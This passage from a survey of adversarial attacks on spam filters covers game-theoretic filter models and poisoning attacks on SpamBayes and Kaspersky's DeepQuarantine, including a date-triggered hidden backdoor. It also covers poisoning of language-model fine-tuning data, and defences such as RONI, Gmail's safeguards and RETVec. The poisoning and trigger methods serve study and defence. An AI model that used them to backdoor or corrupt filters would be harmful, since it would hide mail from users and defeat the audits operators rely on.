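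An attack can reduce false positives in this model because the spammer always disguises a message that would be blocked if it can do so within the model's limits. The adjusted filter therefore treats an unpadded message that looks like spam as legitimate and lets it through. Taken literally, the formula also lets through real spam that hasn't been padded. If a spammer sends "Claim free prize Tuesday" with no padding, the adjusted filter gives it a spam probability of zero, because the model's spammer would have added "meeting" and "agenda". The figures missing from the first row would show how much this matters.

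### Repeated play

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game above continue past one move each. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the latest filter's decisions and attacked that model, and then the defender adjusted the filter again. The adjusted filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but when the spammer could only add words, the defender's utility kept alternating between two values.

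Good words cause the alternation. In one round the spammer adds the best of them to nearly every spam. They are then common in the spam used to train the next model, so they stop being good and the spammer drops them. In the following round's training mail they appear only in legitimate messages, so they become good again and the spammer goes back to them. Each side responds only to the latest round, so the play cycles, as self-play can in rock-paper-scissors.

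A Nash equilibrium would end the cycle, and Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified game where each change either has a fixed cost or is impossible. Finding one by direct search is infeasible in general. If a filter checks only whether each of ten words is present, it can distinguish 1,024 different messages. It can block or pass each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters, a number with 309 digits.

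Lowd and Meek found it unlikely that a spammer would know the filter completely and disguise mail optimally, yet overlook the defender's adjustment. Dalvi and colleagues conceded part of this, since they thought that real players would have only a rough idea of each other's costs. Later models changed these assumptions in different ways:

| Model | What the spammer knows | What the spammer wants | What the defender must know about the spammer |
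|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | The filter before its adjustment | Delivery at the lowest cost | All utilities and costs |
| Feature deletion | The current filter | The most damage to the filter | The maximum number of deletions |
| Stackelberg game | The current filter | His own lowest cost | All costs |
| Nash game | The defender's costs, but not the filter | His own lowest cost | All costs |
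| Randomised filters | Many of the filters' past decisions | Depends on the attack | Whether attacks are targeted |
| Risk analysis | Uncertain | His own highest utility, as he sees it | A range of plausible utilities and beliefs |

### Worst-case feature deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, dropped the spammer's utilities altogether. Their opponent sees the finished filter and may delete up to K features from each message, always choosing the deletions that hurt most. They started from the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to leave a margin between the two classes, and chose its weights w by solving:

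minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ max over deletions [1 − yᵢ · w·x̃ᵢ]₊

Here x̃ᵢ is message i after the deletions, and yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The bracket, which counts as zero when negative, penalises any message on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term penalises large weights, and C sets the balance between the two penalties. The defender wants small weights that still classify the training mail correctly after the worst K deletions.

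The K most damaging deletions are easy to find because they are the features that contribute most to the right answer. With K = 2, the example message loses "prize" (+3.0) and "free" (+2.3), and the scores of the remaining two words sum to zero. To withstand such deletions, a filter has to spread its evidence over more words. The whole problem can be written as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem that solvers handle efficiently, though it needs a variable for every feature of every message. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for up to about 1,000 messages and 1,000 features.

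The experiments used only 50 training messages and deleted up to 50 features from the test messages. On a public set of 4,601 emails, the method made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM, even with nothing deleted. On one author's own mail, it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which neither method did better than always guessing the more common class. The tests were easier for the defender than the theory assumes, because the deletions were random and the defender could tune K on mail with the same number of deletions as the test mail. The model also leaves out good-word attacks, since its opponent can only remove words.

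### Stackelberg and Nash prediction games

A worst-case opponent is more hostile than a real spammer, who wants to sell something and gains nothing from a filter's errors as such. Brückner and Scheffer gave each side its own cost function. The sender, who stands for everybody who sends mail, turns the training messages xᵢ into new versions x′ᵢ, and the two costs are:

Defender: Σ cᵢ · L(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_D/2) · ‖w‖²

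Sender: Σ kᵢ · M(w·x′ᵢ) + (ρ_S/2n) · Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The defender tries to minimise errors on the altered mail (measured by the loss L) while keeping the filter's weights small. The sender tries to minimise spam scores (measured by the loss M) while changing the original messages as little as possible. The factors cᵢ and kᵢ set the importance of each of the n messages to the defender and the sender, and ρ_D and ρ_S set the strength of the penalties on large weights and on changes to the messages. When ρ_S is small, the sender can alter mail with little penalty.

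In the Stackelberg version, the defender leads and chooses:

w* = the w that minimises max [defender's cost at w and X′], over every X′ that minimises the sender's cost at w

The defender picks the filter that will do best once the sender has replied in his own interest. The maximum matters only when several replies suit the sender equally well, in which case the defender assumes the worst of them. Such nested problems are very hard in general, but here the sender's best reply has a simple form. He shifts each message against the filter's weights, changing the most heavily weighted features the most. If his loss is linear in the spam score and all messages matter equally to him, he shifts every message by the same amount. The game then reduces to an SVM with uneven margins, in which spam must score at least 1 + κ and legitimate mail −(1 − κ) or lower. The easier it is to change mail, the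 larger κ becomes.

In the Nash version, both sides choose at the same time, and each choice must be the best reply to the other:

w* minimises the defender's cost given X*, and X* minimises the sender's cost given w*

This drops the assumption that the spammer can inspect the filter, but it brings a new problem. If the game has several equilibria and the two sides aim for different ones, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, stated conditions for a single equilibrium, but Christian Kanzow, a mathematician, later found a flaw in the proof. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, proved a revised version. An equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are smooth and strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed,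 bounded and convex set. It is unique if three more conditions hold:

- The two losses have the same curvature.
- The penalties ρ_D and ρ_S are large enough in combination. For logistic regression with equally weighted messages, it is enough that ρ_D · ρ_S ≥ 1.
- The cost of changing one message doesn't depend on changes to the others, or else both sides give each message the same weight.

The second condition requires the defender to constrain the filter's weights more tightly when spammers can change their mail easily. The bound is conservative, since repeated runs in experiments still reached the same equilibrium when it was violated by a factor of 4. At factors of 8 and 16, some runs failed to settle or headed for different equilibria.

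Brückner and colleagues first tested the filters against a simulated sender who followed the equilibrium exactly. The figures are F-measures, which combine recall with precision (the share of blocked mail that is spam) and have a maximum of 1:

| Mail | Logistic regression, no attack | Nash version, no attack | Logistic regression, attacked | Nash version, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
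| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Using the Nash filter on the email provider's mail lowered performance by 0.033 when there was no attack and raised it by 0.013 when there was one, so it is worthwhile there only if attacks are common. On the mailing lists, the loss was 0.003 and the gain was 0.018.

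In a more telling test on real mail, Brückner and colleagues trained filters on 400 old messages and ran them on later mail, in date order, in 20 batches for each of four collections. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of the 80 batches and significantly worse in 5. The Nash SVM beat a worst-case feature-deletion filter by 57 batches to 3, which suggests that assuming a purely hostile spammer makes a filter perform worse. In a similar test by Brückner and Scheffer, the best Stackelberg filter, which assumes the spammer sees the filter first, beat logistic regression by 57 to 5 but Nash logistic regression by only 16 to 14. That assumption matters a great deal in theory but made almost no difference in this test.

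These results are less useful to a large mail service than they look. The Nash filters' advantage shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 messages, and they took up to 150 times as long to train. The researchers could learn almost nothing from past mail about ρ_S, the sender's cost of making changes, so they used fixed values. Real mail changes over time for many reasons, so some of the gain may come from generally avoiding large weights rather than from predicting what spammers will do. The German web host STRATO helped fund the research, but both papers report only tests on stored mail, where no spammer could react to the new filters.

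### Choosing between filters at random

A defender can also be less predictable by training two filters and picking one at random for each message. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied when this helps. They proved that an attacker who sees enough of a single filter's decisions can copy any filter of a type that the defender could learn efficiently. This covers many more types of filter than Lowd and Meek's proofs, which were limited to linear ones. When the defender picks between two filters at random, even the attacker's best copy is sometimes wrong.

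Suppose the defender uses filter 1 with probability p and filter 2 otherwise. Their error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, with filter 2 at least as accurate, and they disagree on a share Δ of messages. The defender maximises:

β · Δ · min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β) · [p·ε₁ + (1 − p)·ε₂]

The first part is the error in the attacker's copy and the second is the defender's own error, with β setting their relative importance. Both parts change linearly as p rises from 0 to ½, so the defender does best either by always using the better filter (p = 0) or by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two (p = ½). If the filters have error rates of 4% and 2% and disagree on 5% of messages, the coin gives the attacker's copy an error of 2.5% and raises the defender's own error from 2% to 3%. The coin is the better choice at β = 0.5 but not at β = 0.2.

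The best way to choose between the two filters also depends on the attack. If an attacker crafts one message to get past one of the filters, choosing between them with equal probability is always best. The message still gets through with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 97.5% in the example, because two accurate filters agree on almost everything and a message that gets past one usually gets past the other. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender should nearly always use the better filter. Vorobeychik and Li place most spam in this group, so the case for randomising an ordinary spam filter is weak. They place spear phishing (deceptive mail written for a particular victim) closer to a targeted attack.

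### When the defender is unsure about the spammer

The game models so far mostly assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's costs and utilities. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, argue that this assumption makes little sense in security, where opponents try to hide that information. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead treats the spammer's decision as uncertain and estimates how likely each possible decision is.

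Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied the idea to the game of Dalvi and colleagues. The defender gives a message x′ the class c that maximises:

u(c, spam) · P(spam) · Σ P(x → x′) · P(x | spam) + u(c, legitimate) · P(legitimate) · P(x′ | legitimate)

This is the expected utility of the decision, given everything the spammer might have done. The new term is P(x → x′), the defender's probability that a spammer who starts with x will send x′. In the 2004 model it is always 0 or 1.

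To estimate it, the defender looks at the choice from the spammer's side. For each possible change a, the spammer expects:

q · v(blocked, a) + (1 − q) · v(delivered, a)

where q is the chance, in his opinion, that the filter will block the result, and v includes the cost of the change. The defender doesn't know q or v, so a program draws plausible values at random, finds the spammer's best change, and repeats this many times. If 700 of 1,000 draws turn x into x′, then P(x → x′) is 0.7.

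This fixes the filter's weakness against lazy spammers. If the defender thinks that 70% of spammers would pad "Claim free prize Tuesday" and 30% would send it as it is, the odds that the plain version is spam fall from 200:1 to 60:1 instead of to zero. The odds for the padded version are about 7,000:1, so the filter blocks both.

In exchange, the defender has to supply plausible ranges for the spammer's utilities and beliefs, and the program has to account for every original that could have led to the message. Bad guesses about the spammer will still produce a bad filter, though a wide range of guesses should make it less brittle. Like the 2004 model, this one assumes that the spammer has not tampered with the filter's training mail.

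## Poisoning the training data of SpamBayes

A spam filter must learn from recent spam, so spammers write part of its training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed how an attacker could use this against SpamBayes, the free filter that Wittel and Wu had tested with padded spam. SpamBayes had over 700,000 downloads. Two other filters, BogoFilter and SpamAssassin, used much the same learning method, although SpamAssassin combined it with other checks.

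Nelson and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on SpamBayes that aim to cause false positives, known in the Berkeley taxonomy as causative availability attacks. One was indiscriminate and meant to make users switch the filter off. The other was targeted, and a company bidding for a contract might use it to hide a rival's bid from the customer.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes gives every word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). The raw score compares how common the word is in the two kinds of training mail:

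raw score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A word that has occurred only once, in a spam, would get a raw score of 1 on very little evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a neutral value x:

f = (s · x + N · raw score) / (s + N)

N is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how strongly the correction pulls the word's score toward x. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word that occurred once gets 0.75 instead of 1. Once a word has appeared in a few dozen messages, the correction has little effect.

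To judge a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with the scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores by Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. The test produces two numbers: H, which is close to 1 when the word scores are high, and S, which is close to 1 when they are low. The message score is:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

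If a message has only two informative words, H = p(1 − ln p), where p is the product of their scores. S uses the same formula with 1 − f in place of each score f. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider marking legitimate mail as unsure nearly as bad as a false positive, since a user who has to search a folder of unsure mail gains little from the filter.

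### How attack mail changes the scores

The attacks depend on the attacker being able to send mail that the victim will use for training, which Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption. They also assume that this mail is always labelled as spam in the training set, and that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers.

This is a modest assumption. An organisation that retrains every week on all its mail will include the attacker's messages. A user who labels mail by hand will correctly mark them as spam, so checking the labels doesn't help. An attacker who could also get mail labelled as legitimate would have more options, and spammers have tried this at Gmail by reporting spam as "not spam".

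Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker then adds 100 messages that contain both of the following words:

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it, before and after | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 20 | 0, then 100 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Common | 500 | 5, then 105 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

After the attack, the rare word occurs in 100 of 5,100 spams (1.96%) and 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages (0.4%), so its spam score is 1.96/(1.96 + 0.4) = 0.83. The common word occurs in 10% of legitimate mail, so the same 100 messages raise its score much less.

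If a legitimate message has two informative words and both are like the rare one, its score rises from 0.003 to 0.91, and SpamBayes marks it as spam. With one word of each kind, the score is about 0.5, and SpamBayes marks the message as unsure. Real messages have many more words, and enough common ones can still keep a message from being marked as spam. But rare words are often the strongest evidence that a message is legitimate, and they are also the easiest to poison.

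### The dictionary attack

Adding a word to the attack mail raises that word's spam score and barely affects the scores of other words. A higher word score generally raises the score of any message containing the word. The best attack message would therefore contain every word the victim might receive. Such a message is impossible to write, but one containing a whole dictionary comes close. An attacker who sends it does not need to guess which words are good for a particular person, which Graham had argued spammers could not do.

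Nelson and colleagues tested one attack with the 98,568 words in the Aspell spelling dictionary and another with the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. They also simulated the ideal attack, which includes every possible word. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron.

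With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell list did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues still judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter after any of the three attacks. The attacks had only a marginal effect on how SpamBayes classified spam.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set with the Usenet list, and 7 times as many with Aspell. With 101 messages the ratio would be about half that, so the attacker still supplied roughly three quarters of all the words in the training data. Messages with tens of thousands of different words are easy to notice if anyone looks for them.

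### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular message needs far fewer words. The rival bidder can send the customer junk mail containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. If bids follow a template, many other words are easy to guess too. When SpamBayes learns from this mail, the spam scores of those words rise, and the real bid may look like spam.

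Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 others. An attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the verdict on 60% of the targets to spam or unsure. It is unclear how many attack messages this took, because the paper gives the number as both 300 and 16% of the original training set, which would be 800.

In a separate test, the attacker guessed half of each target message's words and sent 100 attack messages, and SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. The same group later repeated the experiment with 10,000 training messages and only targets longer than 100 words. When the attacker knew half the words, about 100 attack messages diverted over 90% of the targets. The small first experiment therefore seems to have understated the danger, at least for longer messages.

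### Rejecting harmful training messages

The first of the two defences that Nelson and colleagues tested is Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures what each new message would do to the filter before letting the filter learn from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail the defender already has.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
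3. Count how many more of the 50 validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, and reject the new message if the average harm is large.

The small training sets are useful here because one bad message among 20 has a large effect. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful of 120 ordinary spams reduced it by 4.4. A threshold between the two figures rejected every dictionary message and no ordinary spam.

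The researchers called these results preliminary, and a larger test by the same group found some drawbacks. RONI again rejected all the dictionary messages, but it also rejected about 3% of harmless mail. With no attack under way, using RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly by two or three percentage points, to 95%. It raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, probably because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long, though the code was not optimised. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter most needs for training.

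RONI did much worse against focused attacks. It can only measure harm to mail the defender already has, and a focused attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet. In the larger test it removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. The second figure is higher because an attack message with more of the target's words also overlaps more with other mail.

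The same difficulty still affects other learning systems. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. They propose that defenders identify and protect the inputs that are easiest to target. For a company awaiting bids, this might mean never letting the filter discard mail from a known bidder.

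### Adjusting the thresholds

The second defence leaves the poisoned mail in the training set and moves the two thresholds instead. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail. If legitimate messages still score lower than spam, new thresholds could separate them again.

The defender trains a filter on half of the training mail and scores the other half. For any threshold t, let A be the number of spams that score below t and B the number of legitimate messages that score above it. The defender then computes:

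g(t) = A / (A + B)

Here g is the share of spam among the messages that a threshold t misclassifies. It rises with t, because a low threshold misclassifies mostly legitimate mail and a high one mostly spam. Nelson and colleagues set the lower and upper thresholds where g is 0.05 and 0.95, or 0.10 and 0.90.

With this defense, SpamBayes never marked legitimate mail as spam under the dictionary attacks, and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set. The user would no longer lose legitimate mail but would have to sort the spam by hand, which is close to what the spammer wanted. The paper's conclusion lists this method among its "two successful defenses", although according to its results section the method failed to separate the two kinds of mail adequately.

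### Would spammers do this?

Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, was not very worried. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, he pointed out that a very similar attack had appeared in a report four years earlier and that he had not seen spammers use it since (Mason, 2008). He suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each message, and thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack.

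Limiting how many words the filter learns from each message would force a dictionary attacker to send many more messages. With a limit of 1,000 words, covering the Usenet list once would take 90 messages, and matching the original 101 copies would take about 9,000, nearly as many as the whole training set. The attacker could reduce this number somewhat by choosing words more carefully.

Mason had co-written the earlier report, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004). He and his colleagues padded every spam in the Ling-Spam collection with about 100 words picked at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, then trained and tested a naive Bayes filter on the result. Precision fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, which means the number of blocked legitimate messages rose from roughly 90 to 235 out of 2,412. When the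 filter used only its most informative words, precision fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

Slides from SpamAssassin (2004) described this as an attack that works. But Stern and colleagues had poisoned every spam in the collection, and they doubted that anyone could do so in practice. The largest spammers would all have to take part, but the added words made spam easier to catch (the filter's recall rose from 99.6% to 100%), so a spammer who left them out would get more mail delivered than competitors who used them. The attack would also be slow against filters that had already learned from plenty of clean mail.

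Nelson and colleagues' attack avoids the first obstacle, since a single sender can put a whole dictionary into each message. It also worked on a filter that had already learned from 10,000 clean messages, probably because many words are rare even in a mailbox of that size. But a spammer still has little incentive to carry out the attack, because if a user gives up on the filter, every spammer benefits, including those who did none of the work.

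Graham-Cumming similarly concluded in 2006 that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". He tried to make a naive Bayes filter more lenient by feeding it spams that each contained one random eight-letter word. These raised the total amount of spam in the training data, and so lowered the spam probability of every other word. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams through, and a defender could undo the effect by deleting rare words from the filter's records. He also noticed that two companies selling other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while one selling a Bayesian filter said it didn't.

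Mason's observation is good evidence about mass-market spam. Some of the Berkeley group's colleagues later received messages full of rare words with no sales pitch, which looked like poisoning attempts, but there were too few to affect a large mail service. His argument is much weaker for focused attacks, because a dishonest bidder gets the whole benefit of blocking a rival's message, needs only one victim, and might never be noticed by someone who studies bulk spam.

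### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The security company Kaspersky tested a version of the dishonest-bidder attack on one of its own products, a neural network called DeepQuarantine. According to *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, DeepQuarantine identifies suspicious mail and holds it for a while so that the rest of the system can scan it again with newer rules. It uses only information from the technical headers, such as their order, the message's unique identifier and the name of the mail program.

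The network trains on customers' mail, which the rest of the anti-spam system labels. An attacker can poison it by sending messages that copy a rival company's header style and have obvious spam in the body. The system correctly labels these messages as spam, and the network learns to associate the rival's headers with spam. This attack depends on controlling the headers, whereas Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker with almost no control over them.

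In the simplest version, the network began to quarantine the rival's real mail once poisoned messages made up about 5% of the training data. With more than 100 million training messages, an attacker would need at least 5 million poisoned ones, which the company's monitoring would probably detect. Some mail programs write the time into the message identifier, so in a second version the researchers gave the poisoned messages the date on which Kaspersky would release the updated network. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data was then enough to make the network treat the rival's mail as suspicious on that day. A third version used a date a year later, since an attacker is unlikely to know the release date.

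None of the attacks visibly changed the network's precision or recall, so all the poisoned versions would have passed the usual tests before release. One company's mail is too small a part of the total to visibly affect those measures. The test data also came from the same source as the training data and contained the same proportion of fake messages, so marking them as spam counted as correct.

The researchers then compared the scores that the old and new networks gave to legitimate mail. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. To find out how much change was normal, they compared networks trained on clean mail from different periods. This check caught the first two attacks but missed the third, because the scores don't change until the chosen date arrives. Securelist recommends auditing the training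 data for such hidden triggers.

### Filtering poisoned data today

Researchers have since developed many other ways to find and remove poisoned training examples. In tests, the defence in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most cases, and never more than 8% of the clean ones. Even that may not be enough, because the attack on this system could still succeed with a few dozen poisoned recordings.

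Filters do worse when the attacker knows about them. *TraceGuard* (2026) observes that adaptive attacks have repeatedly made poisoned data look more like clean data without becoming less effective. Like RONI, a filter in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) looks for training examples with an unusual influence on the model, in this case one that summarises text. It found 90.4% of the poisoned examples at first, but only 73.8% after the attacker spread them across all levels of influence. Nelson and colleagues deliberately did not study attackers who adapt to the defence, so RONI's perfect score against dictionary attacks was measured against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it. An obvious way to try would be to split the dictionary over many short messages, each doing only a little harm.

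Automatic labels like Kaspersky's also remain a weak point. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks on malware detectors that learn from antivirus products' verdicts. Six existing defences gave the detectors only limited protection.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on the data used to fine-tune language models. Filters that stopped standard poisoning attacks did not reliably stop theirs, even when the defender knew exactly how it worked. In most of the tests, though, the attacker poisoned the whole data set, an advantage that a spammer lacks, and the attack became weaker as the poisoned share fell.

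Checking the finished model can catch some of what data filters miss. A second defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* tests the trained model, and it still identified every poisoned model after the attacker had weakened the data filter. Draganov and colleagues sometimes detected their own attack by auditing trained models, but the audits were less effective when the planted behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger. Kaspersky's check similarly missed the attack with the later date.

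## How Gmail and other large mail services defend their filters

In the poisoning attacks on SpamBayes, the attacker's messages always entered the training set as spam. A spammer with accounts at a webmail service can also try to have spam labeled as legitimate, by sending it to those accounts and reporting it as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google researcher Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. He attributes such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups.

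Spammers had earlier attacked another large webmail provider by using bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) discovered this in four months of the provider's user reports, which they studied in *Spam or ham?*. Their detection method identified 1.1 million suspect accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

### False reports and the training data

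At Gmail, user reports also affect how the filter treats a sender. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Google's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes a reputation system that counts how much spam and how much legitimate mail comes from each internet address and domain. The counts come from the filter's own verdicts and from users who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". If a sender's reputation is very low, the filter marks its mail as spam immediately. False reports can therefore help a spammer both by corrupting the training data and by keeping the sending addresses in good standing.

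Even honest reports are hard to learn from, because many users rarely or never make them. Suppose 1,000 people receive a new kind of spam and 300 report it. If Google counted the other 700 copies as legitimate, the filter would learn to let the message through. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose training messages that avoid this problem, but did not publish those rules.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. If 1,000 accounts each report 1,000 spams as legitimate, the filter receives a million false labels. A limit of ten reports per account reduces that to 10,000. But a spammer with 1.1 million hijacked accounts could still supply 11 million labels under that limit, so the defender also needs a way to find those accounts.

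He also recommends comparing each new model with the current one before switching to it. In a dark launch, both models classify the same live mail, but only the current model's classifications take effect. If the new model would pass a large group of messages that the current one blocks, engineers can investigate why. They can also test the new model on a small share of traffic or on past mail. Some disagreement is normal, since retraining is meant to change some classifications. The defender has to decide how much disagreement is suspicious. Kaspersky did this by comparing networks trained on clean mail from different periods.

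Another safeguard is what Bursztein calls a golden dataset, a curated collection of attacks and normal mail that a new model must classify accurately before launch. Spammers can't change this collection by reporting mail, and it is separate from the training mail, unlike the test mail in Kaspersky's experiments. But like RONI, it can only reveal damage to the filtering of the kinds of mail it contains, so it would probably miss an attack on one small company's messages.

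Some people file false reports to get legitimate content penalised, and Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google to eliminate a competitor. He advises services never to penalise anyone based on reports alone, and to first check whether the reports are genuine and look for other evidence. He does not say how far the four attacks shifted Gmail's filter or how much each precaution helped, so his account is better evidence of what Google defends against than of how well the defences work.

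### Making the filter harder to test

Bursztein also describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy when the same attachment appeared several times in a message. The spammer added an invisible first part containing many reputable domain names. This was a good-word attack with domain names as the good words.

Spammers find such tricks by experimenting, so Bursztein advises services to give as little feedback as possible and to delay it. Taylor and colleagues mention two features that would have revealed too much to spammers. Sorting the spam folder by score would encourage users to look for wrongly blocked mail, and putting the score in each message's headers would help people who read their Gmail in another program. But spammers, who regularly send test messages to see what gets delivered, could use the scores too. If a spammer could see a linear filter's scores,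 they could measure a word's weight with a single test message, without first finding a message at the boundary as Lowd and Meek's attacker had to.

A spammer with a Gmail account can still see whether a test message reaches the inbox, so Google also limits testing. It does this mainly by restricting how often one account or internet address can act and by asking frequent users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. If an account could receive 100 test messages before Google noticed, one of Lowd and Meek's attacks, which used 4,262 messages, would need 43 accounts.

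Spammers can buy accounts and internet addresses on a black market, and Bursztein considers rate limits a major reason it exists. Taylor and colleagues had already seen spammers create thousands of accounts by paying people to solve CAPTCHAs or tricking them into it. Rate limits make testing slower and more expensive, which matters most when spammers have to repeat it every time the filter is retrained.

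Bursztein also advises combining different kinds of detector. In 2018 Gmail used a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other methods that Google kept secret. A message padded with good words might get past the linear classifier but still be caught because of its sender's reputation. If three detectors each missed 10% of spam independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. Real detectors do worse because spammers look for ways around several at once. For example, they send from free email services with a good reputation, which Taylor and colleagues describe as a response to better checks on senders.

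### RETVec and disguised words

Spammers also disguise telltale words by misspelling them, inserting invisible characters, or replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. A neural network works on numbers, so a program called a vectorizer first converts the text. Widely used vectorizers such as SentencePiece split text into words and fragments from a fixed vocabulary, often with about 32,000 entries. A disguised word tends to break into fragments that rarely appeared in the spam the filter was trained on.

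*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) encodes characters directly instead of using a vocabulary. Every character in every alphabet has a standard number, called its code point. RETVec writes this number as 24 binary digits and uses up to 16 characters per word, for a total of 384 digits. The Latin letter "e" is number 101, and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it is number 1,077. These numbers differ in three binary digits, so a spammer who replaces one "e" in "free" with the Cyrillic letter changes only 3 of the word's 384 digits.

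Inserting a letter changes much more, because every later letter shifts one place. "Prize" and "prrize" match only in their first two positions. RETVec therefore passes the digits through a small neural network, which turns them into a list of 256 numbers (a vector) that represents the word.

Bursztein and colleagues trained this network on pairs of spellings. They collected 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, added 10% random strings, and made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with typos. The typos were deletions, insertions, substitutions and transpositions, with at most four per word and no more than one for every four letters. Each batch of training examples contained two versions of the same word. Training adjusted the network to give versions of one word similar vectors and different words dissimilar ones. "Prrize" should then have a vector close to that of "prize", so a filter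 trained on one can recognise the other.

To test resistance to deliberate attacks, they trained a small language model to sort news articles by topic, using a different vectorizer each time. They then ran three published attacks, which alter individual characters to make the model fail, on the same 1,000 articles. The averages were:

| Vectorizer | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Successful attacks |
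|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| fastText | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec, encoding only | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec, with trained network | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the character encoding. The pair-wise training made little difference here, though it made models up to 15% more resilient to random typos. Deleted letters remained the hardest typos to handle. RETVec helps, but the attacks still worked almost half the time. A spammer could also use more than one typo per four letters, or insert enough invisible characters to push part of the word past the 16-character limit. A filter can prevent the second attack by removing the invisible characters first.

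Google reported that RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, lowered its false-positive rate by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, by 83%. TPU use fell partly because RETVec allowed Gmail to use a smaller language model without losing performance.

According to Bursztein and colleagues, the 38% is the share of previously missed spam that the new model caught. With the false positive rate held at 0.80%, recall rose by only about 0.51 percentage points. The old model must therefore have missed about 0.51/0.38 = 1.3% of spam, and the new one about 0.8%. They measured this on a stored collection of mail, so the result doesn't show how spammers responded once Gmail was using RETVec.

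### Language models in the filter

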